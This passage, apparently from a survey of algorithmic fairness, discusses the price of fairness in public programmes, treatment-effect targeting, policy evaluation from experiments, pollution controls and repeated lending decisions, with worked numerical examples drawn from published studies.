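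Equalising recall within the 150 places lowered precision to 70.7%, which meant 106 true cases instead of 109, a relative price of 2.8% on gross value. The office could also keep all 150 people and add others from the under-served groups until every group's recall was about 0.81%, which would take 218 places. It could therefore meet the same fairness target by giving up three true cases or by providing 68 extra plans. The second figure is larger because nobody gives up a place, but the extra plans also reach more people who need them.

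A more ambitious target set each group's recall in proportion to its rate of return, to reduce existing disparities in the justice system. Meeting this target required 228 places, or, if the programme kept to 150, lowered precision to the same 70.7%.

The precision of the unadjusted list fell to 69% in the second half of 2017, so the ordinary change between periods was larger than the precision lost to the adjustment. However, balancing recall this closely requires knowing who the true cases are, and an office that has to choose in advance can only use outcomes from an earlier period.

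### Four programmes and a test on later data

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests whether such an adjustment still works when the agency has to set it in advance.

| Programme | Outcome predicted | Places | Base rate | Groups compared | Test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | New jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity | 10 |
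| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhoods with median income above or below $55,000 | 9 |
| Dropout prevention, San Salvador, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students much older than their classmates, and others | 5 |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with higher and lower poverty | 10 |

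The first three were projects with government agencies. The fourth is based on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations, and involves a hypothetical service that would advise teachers whose requests are at risk of missing their funding target.

The method sets a quota for each group using an earlier period with known outcomes. An analyst ranks the people in each group by score and records the group's recall at each person, which is the share of the group's true cases that the programme would find by selecting that person and everyone above them. The analyst then merges the groups into one list, ordered from lowest recall to highest, and takes people from the top until the places are full. The number taken from each group becomes its quota.

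Suppose a programme has nine places. Last year group A had 40 true cases, including four of its five highest-scoring people, and group B had 20, including two of its four highest-scoring people. Selecting those nine people would have given 10% recall in both groups, so this year the programme sets quotas of five for group A and four for group B. It fills them with the highest-scoring people in each group, before anyone knows their outcomes.

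The researchers trained models on one period and used the next period to choose a model and set the quotas. They then retrained the model and measured precision and recall on a third period. An agency could follow the same steps, and the results do not depend on hindsight.

### What happened to precision

The first experiment applied quotas to many models in a single test period in Johnson County. Every unadjusted model had a substantial recall disparity between white and non-white people, so the county could not have removed it by choosing another model. The quotas changed precision by an average of −0.0006, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. On a list of 500 people, that is an average loss of about a third of a true case, with a standard deviation of about four. Some models found slightly more true cases with quotas, which is possible because the scores are imperfect.

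Across the four programmes, initial recall disparities ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to 250% in El Salvador. The quotas greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. The differences in precision were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 in San Jose to 0.84 in Johnson County.

One percentage point of precision is five people on a list of 500, or 100 students on a list of 10,000. The models were about twice as precise as a lottery in three programmes and more than four times as precise in Johnson County. This implies a precision of roughly 85% in San Jose and about 50% elsewhere. Losing one point would then be a relative price of about 1% to 2% of gross value, or 2% to 4% of the gain over a lottery.

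### Changes in time, list size and group size

Further tests in Johnson County compared white, Black and Hispanic people. Without quotas, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. Quotas nearly equalised recall between these two groups, with similar precision over time. Results for Hispanic people were broadly similar but less stable. Precision with and without quotas was also nearly identical at every list size the researchers tried.

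The researchers also tested a composite model, which uses whichever model performs best for each group. It was no more precise overall and was worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population. When the researchers resampled the data to vary that share from 5% to 38%, the composite did worse at low shares and became competitive above 20%.

The likely reason is overfitting. When an analyst compares many models on a small group, the best result may be partly luck. Suppose a group needs 24 true cases to match the recall of the others, and the chosen model appears to be right about 80% of the people it selects, so the analyst sets a quota of 30. If the model is right about only 60% in the next period, those 30 places yield 18 true cases, and the group's recall is too low. Choosing one model for everybody uses more data and is less prone to this error. The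 composite selected too few Hispanic people, which is consistent with this explanation.

Adding a fairness constraint during training did not help either. The researchers trained a model to equalise the groups' false negative rates and selected its 500 highest scorers, but recall was no more equal than on a list from an unconstrained model. The constraint applies at the model's own threshold, and the groups can still differ at the much higher threshold needed to fill only 500 places.

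### Two proposed explanations

Rodolfa and colleagues proposed two hypotheses to explain the low price. One is that when a programme has few places, the threshold is high and many true cases lie just above and just below it. San Jose fits this. If most buildings near the threshold have a serious violation, swapping one for another rarely loses a true case. In El Salvador, the 10,000 places covered about 3% of a yearly cohort of 300,000 students, while about a quarter of students dropped out, so the programme had far more true cases than places.

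The researchers expected the price of fairness to rise in programmes with more places, because those programmes would need larger changes in the thresholds to close a gap. Their test of different list sizes found no such rise within the range it covered. In the later experiments by Goethals and colleagues, however, precision sometimes fell sharply even when places were very scarce, so scarcity alone does not explain why the price was close to zero in these programmes.

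The other proposed reason is that the models predicted about equally well for each group. The four-programme study did not vary how evenly the models predicted, but the theory of Bachmat and Livni Navon supports this explanation by showing that the price of equal opportunity can become high when predictions are much less informative for one group. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for Johnson County by comparing the model's recall and false positive rates by race at different thresholds. The rates were similar among the highest scores, but further down the list the model performed worse for Black people. This is consistent with a low price at 500 places and suggests that the price could rise if the county extended its outreach much further down the list.

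### How far the evidence goes

A p-value of 0.84 means that the data are compatible with a price of zero, but they may also be compatible with a loss that matters. Suppose a programme has five test periods, and the change in precision varies between them with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then extends 3.7 points either side of the average, so a loss of three points could not be ruled out even if the average were zero. To show that the price is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss matters and show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

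The number of test periods also overstates the amount of evidence. Johnson County had ten, each with a 12-month outcome, from about six years of data, so the outcome windows must overlap and the ten results are not independent. The small estimated differences, none above one point, support a low price better than the p-values do.

The researchers had worked on three of the programmes and designed the fourth to resemble their usual projects, so the four are not a random sample. All four offer assistance or protection, have few places compared with the number of true cases, and measure fairness by recall. The results don't show how much value would be lost under statistical parity, or whether equalising recall by race would create new gaps by sex.

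The evidence is stronger than in lending in one respect, because jail bookings, school enrolment and donations are on record whether or not a programme selects someone. The researchers could therefore check outcomes both for people who gained places and for people who lost them. Housing is an exception, because a violation may go unnoticed until someone inspects the building.

The law may limit an agency's use of such quotas. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, point out that US law prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment, and they argue that similar restrictions apply to credit. The Los Angeles researchers discussed whether *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court employment case, rules out adjusting an algorithm's results by race. Some legal scholars think it might. Others reply that the harm in that case was withdrawing a benefit people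 had already earned, so the ruling need not prevent an agency from improving its future decisions. Quotas based on neighbourhood income or school poverty do not directly raise the same objection.

### Newer results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies used different designs, so they test how widely the finding applies more than they replicate it. Baumann describes models for allocating 100 places in a homelessness-prevention programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Black people were 14% of the population but 60% of those who became homeless. The aim was for the models' recall to be at least as high for Black people as for white people. The models met this aim without any adjustment, with average Black-to-white recall ratios of 1.34 and 1.14, so the price of fairness was zero. Exact equality would have required swaps, this time in favour of white people.

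Results from a college in Ontario were much less favourable. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied six adjustments to the scores of a model that predicts which students will succeed, and tested them on 42,138 records. Adjustments that preserved accuracy barely narrowed the gaps between groups. One that equalised selection rates flagged about half of all students, far more than the 8% to 25% or so that advisers could realistically contact. Another nearly eliminated a gender gap among successful students, but raised the share of struggling students it missed from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

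Two of the adjustments widened the gap between domestic and international students because they treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often.

These failures are serious, but they are not evidence that recall quotas lose much value, because none of the six adjustments equalised recall among struggling students within a fixed number of places. The adjustment that flagged half the students had a target of 50%, whereas quotas of 20% in each group would have equalised selection rates within the advisers' capacity.

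Singh and colleagues similarly report that standard fairness methods became almost useless when a programme could select only 25% of people. They instead apply one threshold to everybody and raise it when too many people would be selected. The capacity limit determined the final threshold in more than 80% of their tests. In those cases the rule selects the highest scorers, as the unadjusted policy does, so it stays within the limit but cannot narrow a recall gap.

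The price of fairness can also depend heavily on the choice of model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, closing 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point for a random forest, 14.8 points for logistic regression and 15.9 points for gradient boosting. These are losses of accuracy under a different fairness metric, but they show why an agency should not assume that a low price of fairness for one model applies to another.

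Better data can improve accuracy and fairness together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines US property tax assessments, which tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Adding property characteristics to a simple model significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding census data to existing assessments had significant effects in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229. Neither change imposed a fairness constraint, so the study did not measure a price of fairness. The results suggest that an agency with poor data should improve it before concluding that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

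More accurate property tax assessments are not necessarily fairer. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often, and successful appeals can make assessments more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax burden onto owners of cheaper homes.

### Finding people and helping them

Precision doesn't measure how much a programme benefits the people it correctly identifies. Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) report a trial in Johnson County that randomly assigned people to receive mental health outreach or only the existing services. Among the highest-risk people without the outreach, 51% returned to jail within a year. The outreach lowered this by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Average days in jail fell by about 12 from 44 (p = 0.08), and the share of people using the county's mental health services rose by 11 percentage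 points from 16%.

At a precision of 51%, 255 of 500 such people count as successes, but outreach is estimated to keep fewer than 20 people out of jail. The trial gives some support for targeting by risk, since effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent among lower-risk people. But it did not use the recall quotas, so it cannot show how much they would reduce the programme's benefit. Replacing one person with another who is equally likely to return to jail leaves expected precision unchanged, but it reduces the benefit if outreach would have helped the first person more.

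## Policies judged by the effect of the decision

Reminders and training courses, like the outreach in Johnson County, are meant to change outcomes. The value of selecting someone therefore depends on how much the decision changes what happens to them, so a good prediction of the outcome is not enough to decide whom to select.

### Predicted outcomes and treatment effects

Let Y(1) be the outcome a person would have with the message or course, and Y(0) the outcome without it. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so analysts estimate the average effect among people with the same features x:

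τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

So far, the worked example has valued the training programme by the number of successes among the people it admits. To measure its effect instead, suppose that applicants with an 80% chance of success if admitted would have a 70% chance if turned away, those with a 60% chance would have a 30% chance, and those with a 30% chance would do no worse without the programme. Admitting the 200 applicants with an 80% chance then adds only 20 successes. Each of the 30 swaps for statistical parity replaces an applicant whose chance rises by 10 percentage points with one whose chance rises by 30, so the swaps raise the total to 26.

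Ranking applicants by treatment effect works much better than either policy. The programme would fill its places from the 250 applicants in the 60% band and add 60 successes. Since 150 of those applicants are in group A and 100 are in group B, it could admit 120 from A and 80 from B, meeting statistical parity without losing any successes. The loss of 6 successes calculated earlier came from counting people who would have succeeded anyway.

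If c is the cost of treating one person, the value of a policy d is

V(d) = E[Y(0)] + E[d(X)(τ(X) − c)].

This has the same form as the bail formula, with τ in place of the risk p, so the best unadjusted policy treats everyone whose effect exceeds c.

Predicted need can be a poor guide to τ. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two experiments with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. Randomly chosen students received texts and emails about renewing their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Giving priority to the students least likely to apply did very poorly. The best approach started with students who had an intermediate chance of applying and left the least likely until last. Reminding half of the students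 in this order achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

One model that worked well assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. With a factor of 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying gains 6.5 percentage points, but one with a 5% chance gains 1.4 points and one with a 95% chance gains 1.1.

Treatment effects are harder to learn than outcomes. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor households in India, job training, a remedy for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. High-risk people tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very noisy. When effects were predicted from people's features, targeting by effect was clearly better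 than targeting by risk in only one trial, the one on class sizes. They then simulated accurate estimates by using people's actual outcomes in the ranking, and targeting by effect did better in all five trials.

Some policymakers target by risk because they care more about people who are worse off. Sharma and Wilder found that giving those people more weight rarely changed the ranking where effect estimates were informative. To prefer targeting by risk, a policymaker would usually have to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th.

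Weak estimates of τ also make fairness adjustments look cheap, as poor predictions did in earlier examples.

### Estimating many policies from one experiment

A randomised experiment can price policies that nobody has deployed. For any policy, some people happened to receive the treatment the policy would have given them. Their outcomes show how the policy would perform, once the analyst corrects for how likely each assignment was. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) gives the standard formula:

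estimated V(d) = (1/n) × Σ 1{Tᵢ = d(xᵢ)} × Yᵢ / e(Tᵢ).

Here n is the number of people in the experiment, Tᵢ is the treatment person i received, and e(Tᵢ) is the probability of receiving it. The indicator 1{ } is 1 if that treatment is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability weights each matching person to also represent similar people who received a different treatment.

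Suppose a charity has 400 men and 400 women on its list and sends a message to a random quarter of each. After the cost of messages and gifts, it receives an average of $5 from men with a message and $2 from men without one. From women it receives $3 with a message and $4 without. A person with a message counts four times (1/0.25), and a person without one counts 1.33 times (1/0.75). The estimate for messaging only men is

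(100 × $5 × 4 + 300 × $4 × 1.33) / 800 = $4.50.

| Policy | People whose assignment matches | Estimated value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Message men only | 100 men with a message, 300 women without | $4.50 |
| Message everyone | 100 men and 100 women with a message | $4.00 |
| Message no one | 300 men and 300 women without a message | $3.00 |

If the charity knows only people's gender, the best policy is to message only men. The best policy that messages men and women at equal rates is to message everyone. The price of statistical parity is therefore $0.50 per person. A plain average over the 400 people who match the men-only policy would put its value at $4.25, which is too low because three quarters of them are women.

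Two precautions make these estimates more reliable. To avoid overfitting, the analyst should choose policies on one part of the data and evaluate them on another. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* kept 30% of its data for evaluation. The second precaution, from *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020), is to calculate the weights from the share of people who actually received each treatment, among those for whom the policy prescribes it. If 110 of the 400 men got a message, a weight of four would make them stand for 440 men, so the weight should be 400/110, or about 3.64.

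The method discards everyone whose assignment doesn't match, so it can be imprecise. Sharma and Wilder used a "doubly robust" version that starts from a model's prediction for each person and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's errors. Its estimates are right on average if either the model or the assignment probabilities are right.

### Messages to potential blood donors

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) applies this approach to an experiment with 60,000 potential donors at a Chinese blood bank. The bank sent a randomly chosen group of them a text message offering a small grocery coupon for donating. The paper values 200 ml of blood at 220 RMB, a coupon at 40 RMB and a message at 1 RMB.

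At these values, a message that raises someone's chance of donating 300 ml from 1% to 2% brings in blood worth 3.3 RMB on average. The message costs 1 RMB to send and 0.8 RMB in coupons, so the bank gains 1.5 RMB. Messaging someone who has a 5% chance of donating with or without a message loses the bank 3 RMB, even though that person is more likely to donate.

Enouen and colleagues trained one neural network on people who had received a message and another on people who had not, and estimated the message's effect as the difference between the two predictions. They then built a simpler model that reproduced the networks' predictions as a sum of terms, each depending on one or two features. This let them remove what the networks had learned about gender or age without retraining the networks.

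Equality of treatment was measured as the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, so 100% means statistical parity. Equality of outcome was the corresponding ratio of average outcomes among the people each policy would message.

Removing a term that combined gender and weight raised equality of treatment between men and women from 92.4% to 98.6%, while the benefit stayed at 2.98 RMB per person. Removing the age terms raised equality of treatment between people under 30 and older people from 85.0% to 94.6%, and the benefit stayed at 2.97 RMB. Removing only 80% of the age terms raised it further, to 98.4%, so full removal probably overcorrected. Equality of outcome improved less, from 57.4% to 59.7% for gender and from 61.5% to 65.6% for age.

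These steady averages are weak evidence that the adjustments cost nothing. The network earned 0.24 RMB more per person than random messaging, which earned 2.74 RMB. The margins on the network's results were about 0.15 RMB, both with and without the adjustments. A loss of 0.15 RMB would fit within the margin but remove more than 60% of the network's gain.

Enouen and colleagues do not define their margins, and the true uncertainty about each policy's value is probably larger. About 1% of people donated, and each donation was worth roughly 300 RMB. Even a plain average over all 60,000 people would therefore have a standard error of about

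√(0.01 × 300² / 60,000) = 0.12 RMB,

which gives a 95% margin of 0.24 RMB. A direct comparison of two policies can be more precise, because they share most of their random error if they make the same decision for most people. Suppose the bank had messaged half of the people in the experiment and the adjustment changed the decision for 5% of them. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.05 RMB, and a loss of 0.1 RMB, or about 40% of the gain, could still go unnoticed. The study gives no margin for the difference itself.

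The researchers also tried many pairs of thresholds for men and women. They picked the best pair for each of three goals and tested it on separate data.

| Thresholds chosen for | Benefit per person (RMB) | Equality of treatment | Equality of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal (default) | 2.91 ± 0.14 | 92.0% | 55.2% |
| Highest benefit | 3.17 ± 0.31 | 33.7% | 70.7% |
| Equality of treatment | 2.93 ± 0.09 | 98.1% | 58.8% |
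| Equality of outcome | 2.95 ± 0.15 | 54.6% | 76.9% |

No pair achieved both kinds of equality. Men who received the offer were more likely to donate than women who received it. To bring the averages closer together, the bank would have to message more men, including less responsive ones, and fewer women, which would make treatment less equal. Equality of outcome between men and women was only 62.8% even under random messaging, so the algorithm did not create this difference.

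The default network also appears to be the wrong baseline, because the best available policy in the table earned 3.17 RMB. The thresholds chosen for equal treatment earned 0.24 RMB (7.6%) less than that, a loss as large as the network's gain over random messaging. This estimate could be too high, because the researchers chose those thresholds only to make treatment equal and did not look for the equal policy with the highest benefit. The price could also be zero, because the 3.17 RMB estimate has a wide margin of error.

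The choice of model can matter as much as an adjustment. In a second experiment, the retailer Collage.com offered some customers gifts for referring friends. Two models earned 27.6 and 27.7 cents per customer, but equality of treatment between men and women was 94% under one and 72% under the other. The margins of four to five cents are again much larger than the gain over random offers, a little over one cent.

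### Employment programmes in Switzerland

Later work has moved from a single message to a choice among several programmes. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used records of people unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how many of the next 31 months each person would spend in work with a vocational, computer or language course, an employment programme, help with job search, or no programme. They aimed to give Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women equal access to each option, which extends statistical parity to more than two choices.

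The policies could use a person's age, past earnings and whether they had a degree. Since these differ between the groups, the researchers replaced each value with the person's rank within their own group. Suppose a Swiss man who earned CHF 60,000 and a foreign woman who earned CHF 35,000 each earned more than 40% of the people in their group. Their adjusted earnings would be equal.

Next, the researchers fitted a policy tree, which assigns people to programmes through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They used a computer search to find the tree with the most predicted months of employment. They then converted each cut-off back into ordinary units, which gave each group its own threshold. For example, a cut-off at the 40th percentile becomes CHF 60,000 for Swiss men and CHF 35,000 for foreign women. Many people tie on a yes-or-no feature such as having a degree, so a lottery decides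 which branch some of them follow.

This procedure makes each feature independent of group membership, but combinations of features can still reveal it. Bearth and colleagues measured the remaining association between group and programme with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related).

| Policy | Average months employed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.528 | 0.065 |
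| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| Tree with adjusted features and predictions | 17.882 | 0.077 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 |
| The same, with adjusted predictions | 18.152 | 0.028 |

The fairest tree loses 0.027 months of work, less than one day, compared with the tree that uses gender and nationality. The more flexible policy gives each person the programme with the best predicted outcome for them, and adjusting its predictions loses 0.022 months.

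The price is low partly because targeting adds little value. Giving everyone the same option always satisfies statistical parity, so without capacity limits the price cannot exceed the gain from targeting. Xue and colleagues find the same ceiling for individual fairness, where the strictest rule gives everyone the same option. Here, the unadjusted tree gains only 0.036 months over assigning everyone to a computer course, and the fairness adjustment loses about three quarters of that gain. For the flexible policy, targeting gains 0.301 months and the adjustment loses only 7% of it. Bearth and colleagues report no margins of error for these differences, and a change of a few thousandths of a month would considerably alter the three-quarters figure.

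Results for the last 12 months of the period are more informative because few people were still on a course. Targeting with a tree added 0.122 months compared with the best single programme, and the fairness adjustment reduced this gain by 0.018 months, or 15%. The adjustment also lowered Cramér's V from 0.252 to 0.029. Leaving out gender and nationality instead raised it to 0.354, because the remaining features acted as substitutes for them.

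A small average loss can hide larger individual ones. Compared with the tree that leaves out gender and nationality, the fairest tree changed nothing on average for 90% of people. Another 4.9% lost and 5.0% gained, in these groups:

| Group | People | Average change in months employed | Average age | Average past earnings (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | 185 | −2.16 | 42 | 25,671 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 42 | 27,756 |
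| No change | 10,688 | 0 | 36 | 43,965 |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 42 | 27,246 |
| Large gain | 196 | +1.97 | 43 | 28,049 |

The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Both affected older people with low past earnings, so the adjustment mostly moved opportunities among people who were already in a weak position. Women made up 54% of those with large losses and 58% of those with large gains. People with large losses were three times as likely as those with large gains to live in a big city.

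Caseworkers assigned the programmes, so the estimates are right only if the records include everything that influenced both the assignment and later employment. The simulated policies ignore budgets and capacity. Caseworkers placed about a quarter of people in a programme and 1.4% in computer courses, whereas the fairest tree gives everyone a programme and sends 81% to computer courses. If places were limited, people would have to compete for them, and the price of fairness could be quite different.

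Equal access also has to suit the programme. If a course teaches only the local language, giving native speakers an equal share of the places would help nobody.

### Pollution controls at American power plants

The price of fairness was much higher in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines where to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power plants. Wind carries the pollution a long way, so a scrubber at one plant can affect mortality in many distant communities. The researchers combined data on 459 plants with a model of how pollution travels and the records of about 2.2 million people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

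The study compared the poorest quarter of postal areas with the rest, measuring poverty by the share of Medicare members who also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It defined the fairness gap as the difference in health benefit between the two groups of areas. It therefore equalised the effects of decisions, whereas the Swiss study equalised access to programmes.

Kim and colleagues also used a different rule to choose the fair policy. As *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes it, the policymaker first finds every policy under which neither group could do better without the other doing worse, and only then picks the fairest of them. Suppose there is money for one scrubber, and three plants are possible sites:

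| Plant | Deaths prevented in richer areas | Deaths prevented in poorer areas | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Plant X prevents the most deaths. Plant Z has no gap, but the rule excludes it because both groups would be better off with a scrubber at X. The rule selects Y, which is better than X for poorer areas but prevents 6 fewer deaths overall. An organisation that required only a gap of zero would have to choose Z, which prevents 10 fewer deaths than X.

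In the actual data, nearly all scrubbers reduced mortality, but poorer areas benefited less. The policies that maximised total benefit concentrated on certain plants in the Southeast and central United States, which widened the gap between richer and poorer areas. The fair policy narrowed this gap but prevented fewer deaths, mainly because richer areas gained less.

The researchers also measured the price of fairness as extra spending. Putting a scrubber at every plant would cost about $48.8 billion, and they tested budgets of 10%, 12%, 20% and so on up to 100% of that amount. Starting with no scrubbers, they found a fair policy at 12% but not at 10%. The 12% budget was enough to pay for the scrubbers that existed in 2005. Starting from those scrubbers, they found no fair way to add more until the budget reached 30%, or $14.6 billion.

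They then required that richer areas gain at least as much as they would under the benefit-maximising policy with a 20% budget. A fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% to meet this requirement, and at least 60% when the benefit-maximising policy had 50%. Protecting the richer areas required up to about $4.9 billion more in each case and still left a wider gap than the fair policy without this protection.

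The fairness adjustment loses more value here partly because a scrubber cannot be directed at one group. Each scrubber affects both groups of areas in proportions that depend on the wind and on where people live, whereas in the Swiss programmes one person's loss could offset another's gain. In an extreme simulated case, one group benefited from scrubbers at 99.6% of plants and the other from scrubbers at only 3.9%. The fair policy limited the gap by giving up much of the first group's benefit, even when the budget grew.

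The price of fairness is uncertain here. Kim and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for the fair policies, and they assumed that installation costs were known and that health effects rise in proportion to exposure. The trade-off between total benefit and fairness is easier to trust than the exact budgets, because the benefit-maximising policies produced more total benefit and a wider gap than the fair policy both with and without the existing scrubbers.

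## Repeated decisions and later effects

Many organisations make repeated decisions about the same people, and each round affects the next. A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score and a default lowers it, so this year's lending policy affects next year's applicants. A fairness adjustment that seems to lose the lender a lot of money in one round may make applicants more creditworthy in later rounds. Even if the loss seems small, the adjustment may leave the people it targets with worse scores.

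### How parity can help or harm the group it targets

The standard model comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Besides the bank's expected profit on a loan, it tracks the effect on the borrower's credit score. If an applicant repays with probability p, a loan changes the score by an average of

p × rise after repayment − (1 − p) × fall after default.

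People who get no loan keep the same score. A policy's effect on a group is the average change in score over all its members.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and raises the borrower's score by 75 points, while a default costs the bank $500 and lowers the score by 150. The bank breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying, but a loan raises the expected score of any applicant whose chance is above 67%.

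| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score | Share of disadvantaged group | Share of advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | +52.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 75% | −$50 | +18.75 | 30% | 0% |
| 40% | −$260 | −60 | 50% | 20% |

Without an adjustment, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, and the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Lending to people with a 75% chance as well would raise the average by 16.1 points, the largest possible gain. Any further loans would go to people who will probably default. If the bank lent to 77% of the group, the average would not change, and beyond that it would fall.

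Under statistical parity, the bank chooses whichever common lending rate earns the most. That rate depends on the sizes of the groups.

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Share of each group that gets loans | Change in disadvantaged group's average score | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | +10.5, the same as without parity | 60% |
| 30% | 50% | +16.1 | 52% |
| 10% | 80% | −1.9 | 31% |

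Parity costs the bank least in the one case where parity harms the group. When the group is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to its members than by refusing profitable loans to the majority.

Equal opportunity would do much better in that case. The bank would lend to 50% of the disadvantaged group and about 60% of the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group's average score would rise by 16.1 points. The relative price would be 30%, almost the same as under parity, so the one-period price does not show that one adjustment helps the group and the other harms it.

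Liu and colleagues proved that both metrics can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither metric is always better. The unadjusted policy never lowers the average as long as the bank's break-even chance of repayment is higher than the chance at which a borrower's score is expected to stay the same. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If the group has a few very reliable borrowers and many very unreliable ones, the bank may already lend to most of the members who would repay, and equalising recall then means lending to fewer of them. An adjustment is more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group's chances of repayment, because it was then lending to the group too little.

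They also suggest directly maximizing the group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example with a 10% share, the bank could lend to the people with a 75% chance and leave the advantaged group's loans alone. This gains the full 16.1 points at a price of 5%. The approach requires a good model of how loans change scores, which a bank may not have.

Their tests on credit scores from 2003 matched the theory. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated lending, where methods designed for fairness in a single round failed to achieve it over time.

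### Why the one-period price can approach 100%

Jabbari and Wang use the same model to sort applicants into four categories. The last column applies the loan terms above.

| Category | Expected profit | Expected change in score | Chance of repaying in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Positive | Positive | Above 83% |
| Investment candidate | Negative | Positive | 67% to 83% |
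| Unprofitable and degrading | Negative | Negative | Below 67% |
| Extractive candidate | Positive | Negative | None |

Extractive candidates would exist if the bank charged much more interest. If a repaid loan earned $500, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would be profitable but would lose 15 points on average. Jabbari and Wang's theorems assume there are no such borrowers.

Their fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions, which must stay within a tolerance. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and raises the score by 1, while a default costs 1.1 and lowers the score by 1. Half the population belongs to an advantaged group that always repays. The other half has slightly lower scores and a 52.4% chance of repaying, which is the bank's break-even point. Lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group earns nothing and raises its average score by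 only 0.048, while doing the same for the advantaged group would raise its average by 1. If the averages must stay within 0.05 of each other, the bank can lend to only about 10% of the advantaged group and loses about 90% of its profit. With a tighter tolerance and a default cost closer to 1, the share of profit lost can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

This case is rather artificial, because a tiny difference in score separates people who always repay from people who default almost half the time. Another theorem gives the same result for groups whose score distributions are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 990 of them have the same low score and would almost certainly default. The other ten always repay in the advantaged group, while in the disadvantaged group the bank would only break even on them. The distributions differ for only 1% of people, but the bank loses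 about 95% of its profit if it must keep the averages practically equal and never lends to the 990.

The profit at stake, however, was only 10 units from 2,000 people. Ten loans can raise the average score of 1,000 people by only 0.01, so a tolerance slightly above 0.01 would remove the loss. The theorem proves that the price of fairness can be high even when the groups are similar, but it gives no reason to expect a high price. Jabbari and Wang also give conditions for a lower price, mainly that the disadvantaged group has enough profitable borrowers to close the gap. Their guarantee is weak because it still allows a loss of at least 87.5%.

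They calculated one-period prices for FICO scores of white and Black borrowers and for synthetic scores. The price fell to zero in both, but at a looser tolerance for the FICO scores. This is plausible because one round of lending can change a group's average score by only a limited amount.

### Investing until the price shrinks

The result can reverse over many rounds. Investment candidates lose the bank money at first, but their scores tend to rise. If the bank keeps lending to them, they should eventually reach the top of the scale, where nobody defaults. The bank takes the early losses once and then earns as much from these people as it could under any policy. A bank with no fairness adjustment would make the same loans if it planned far enough ahead, so a fairness requirement that these loans satisfy costs little or nothing.

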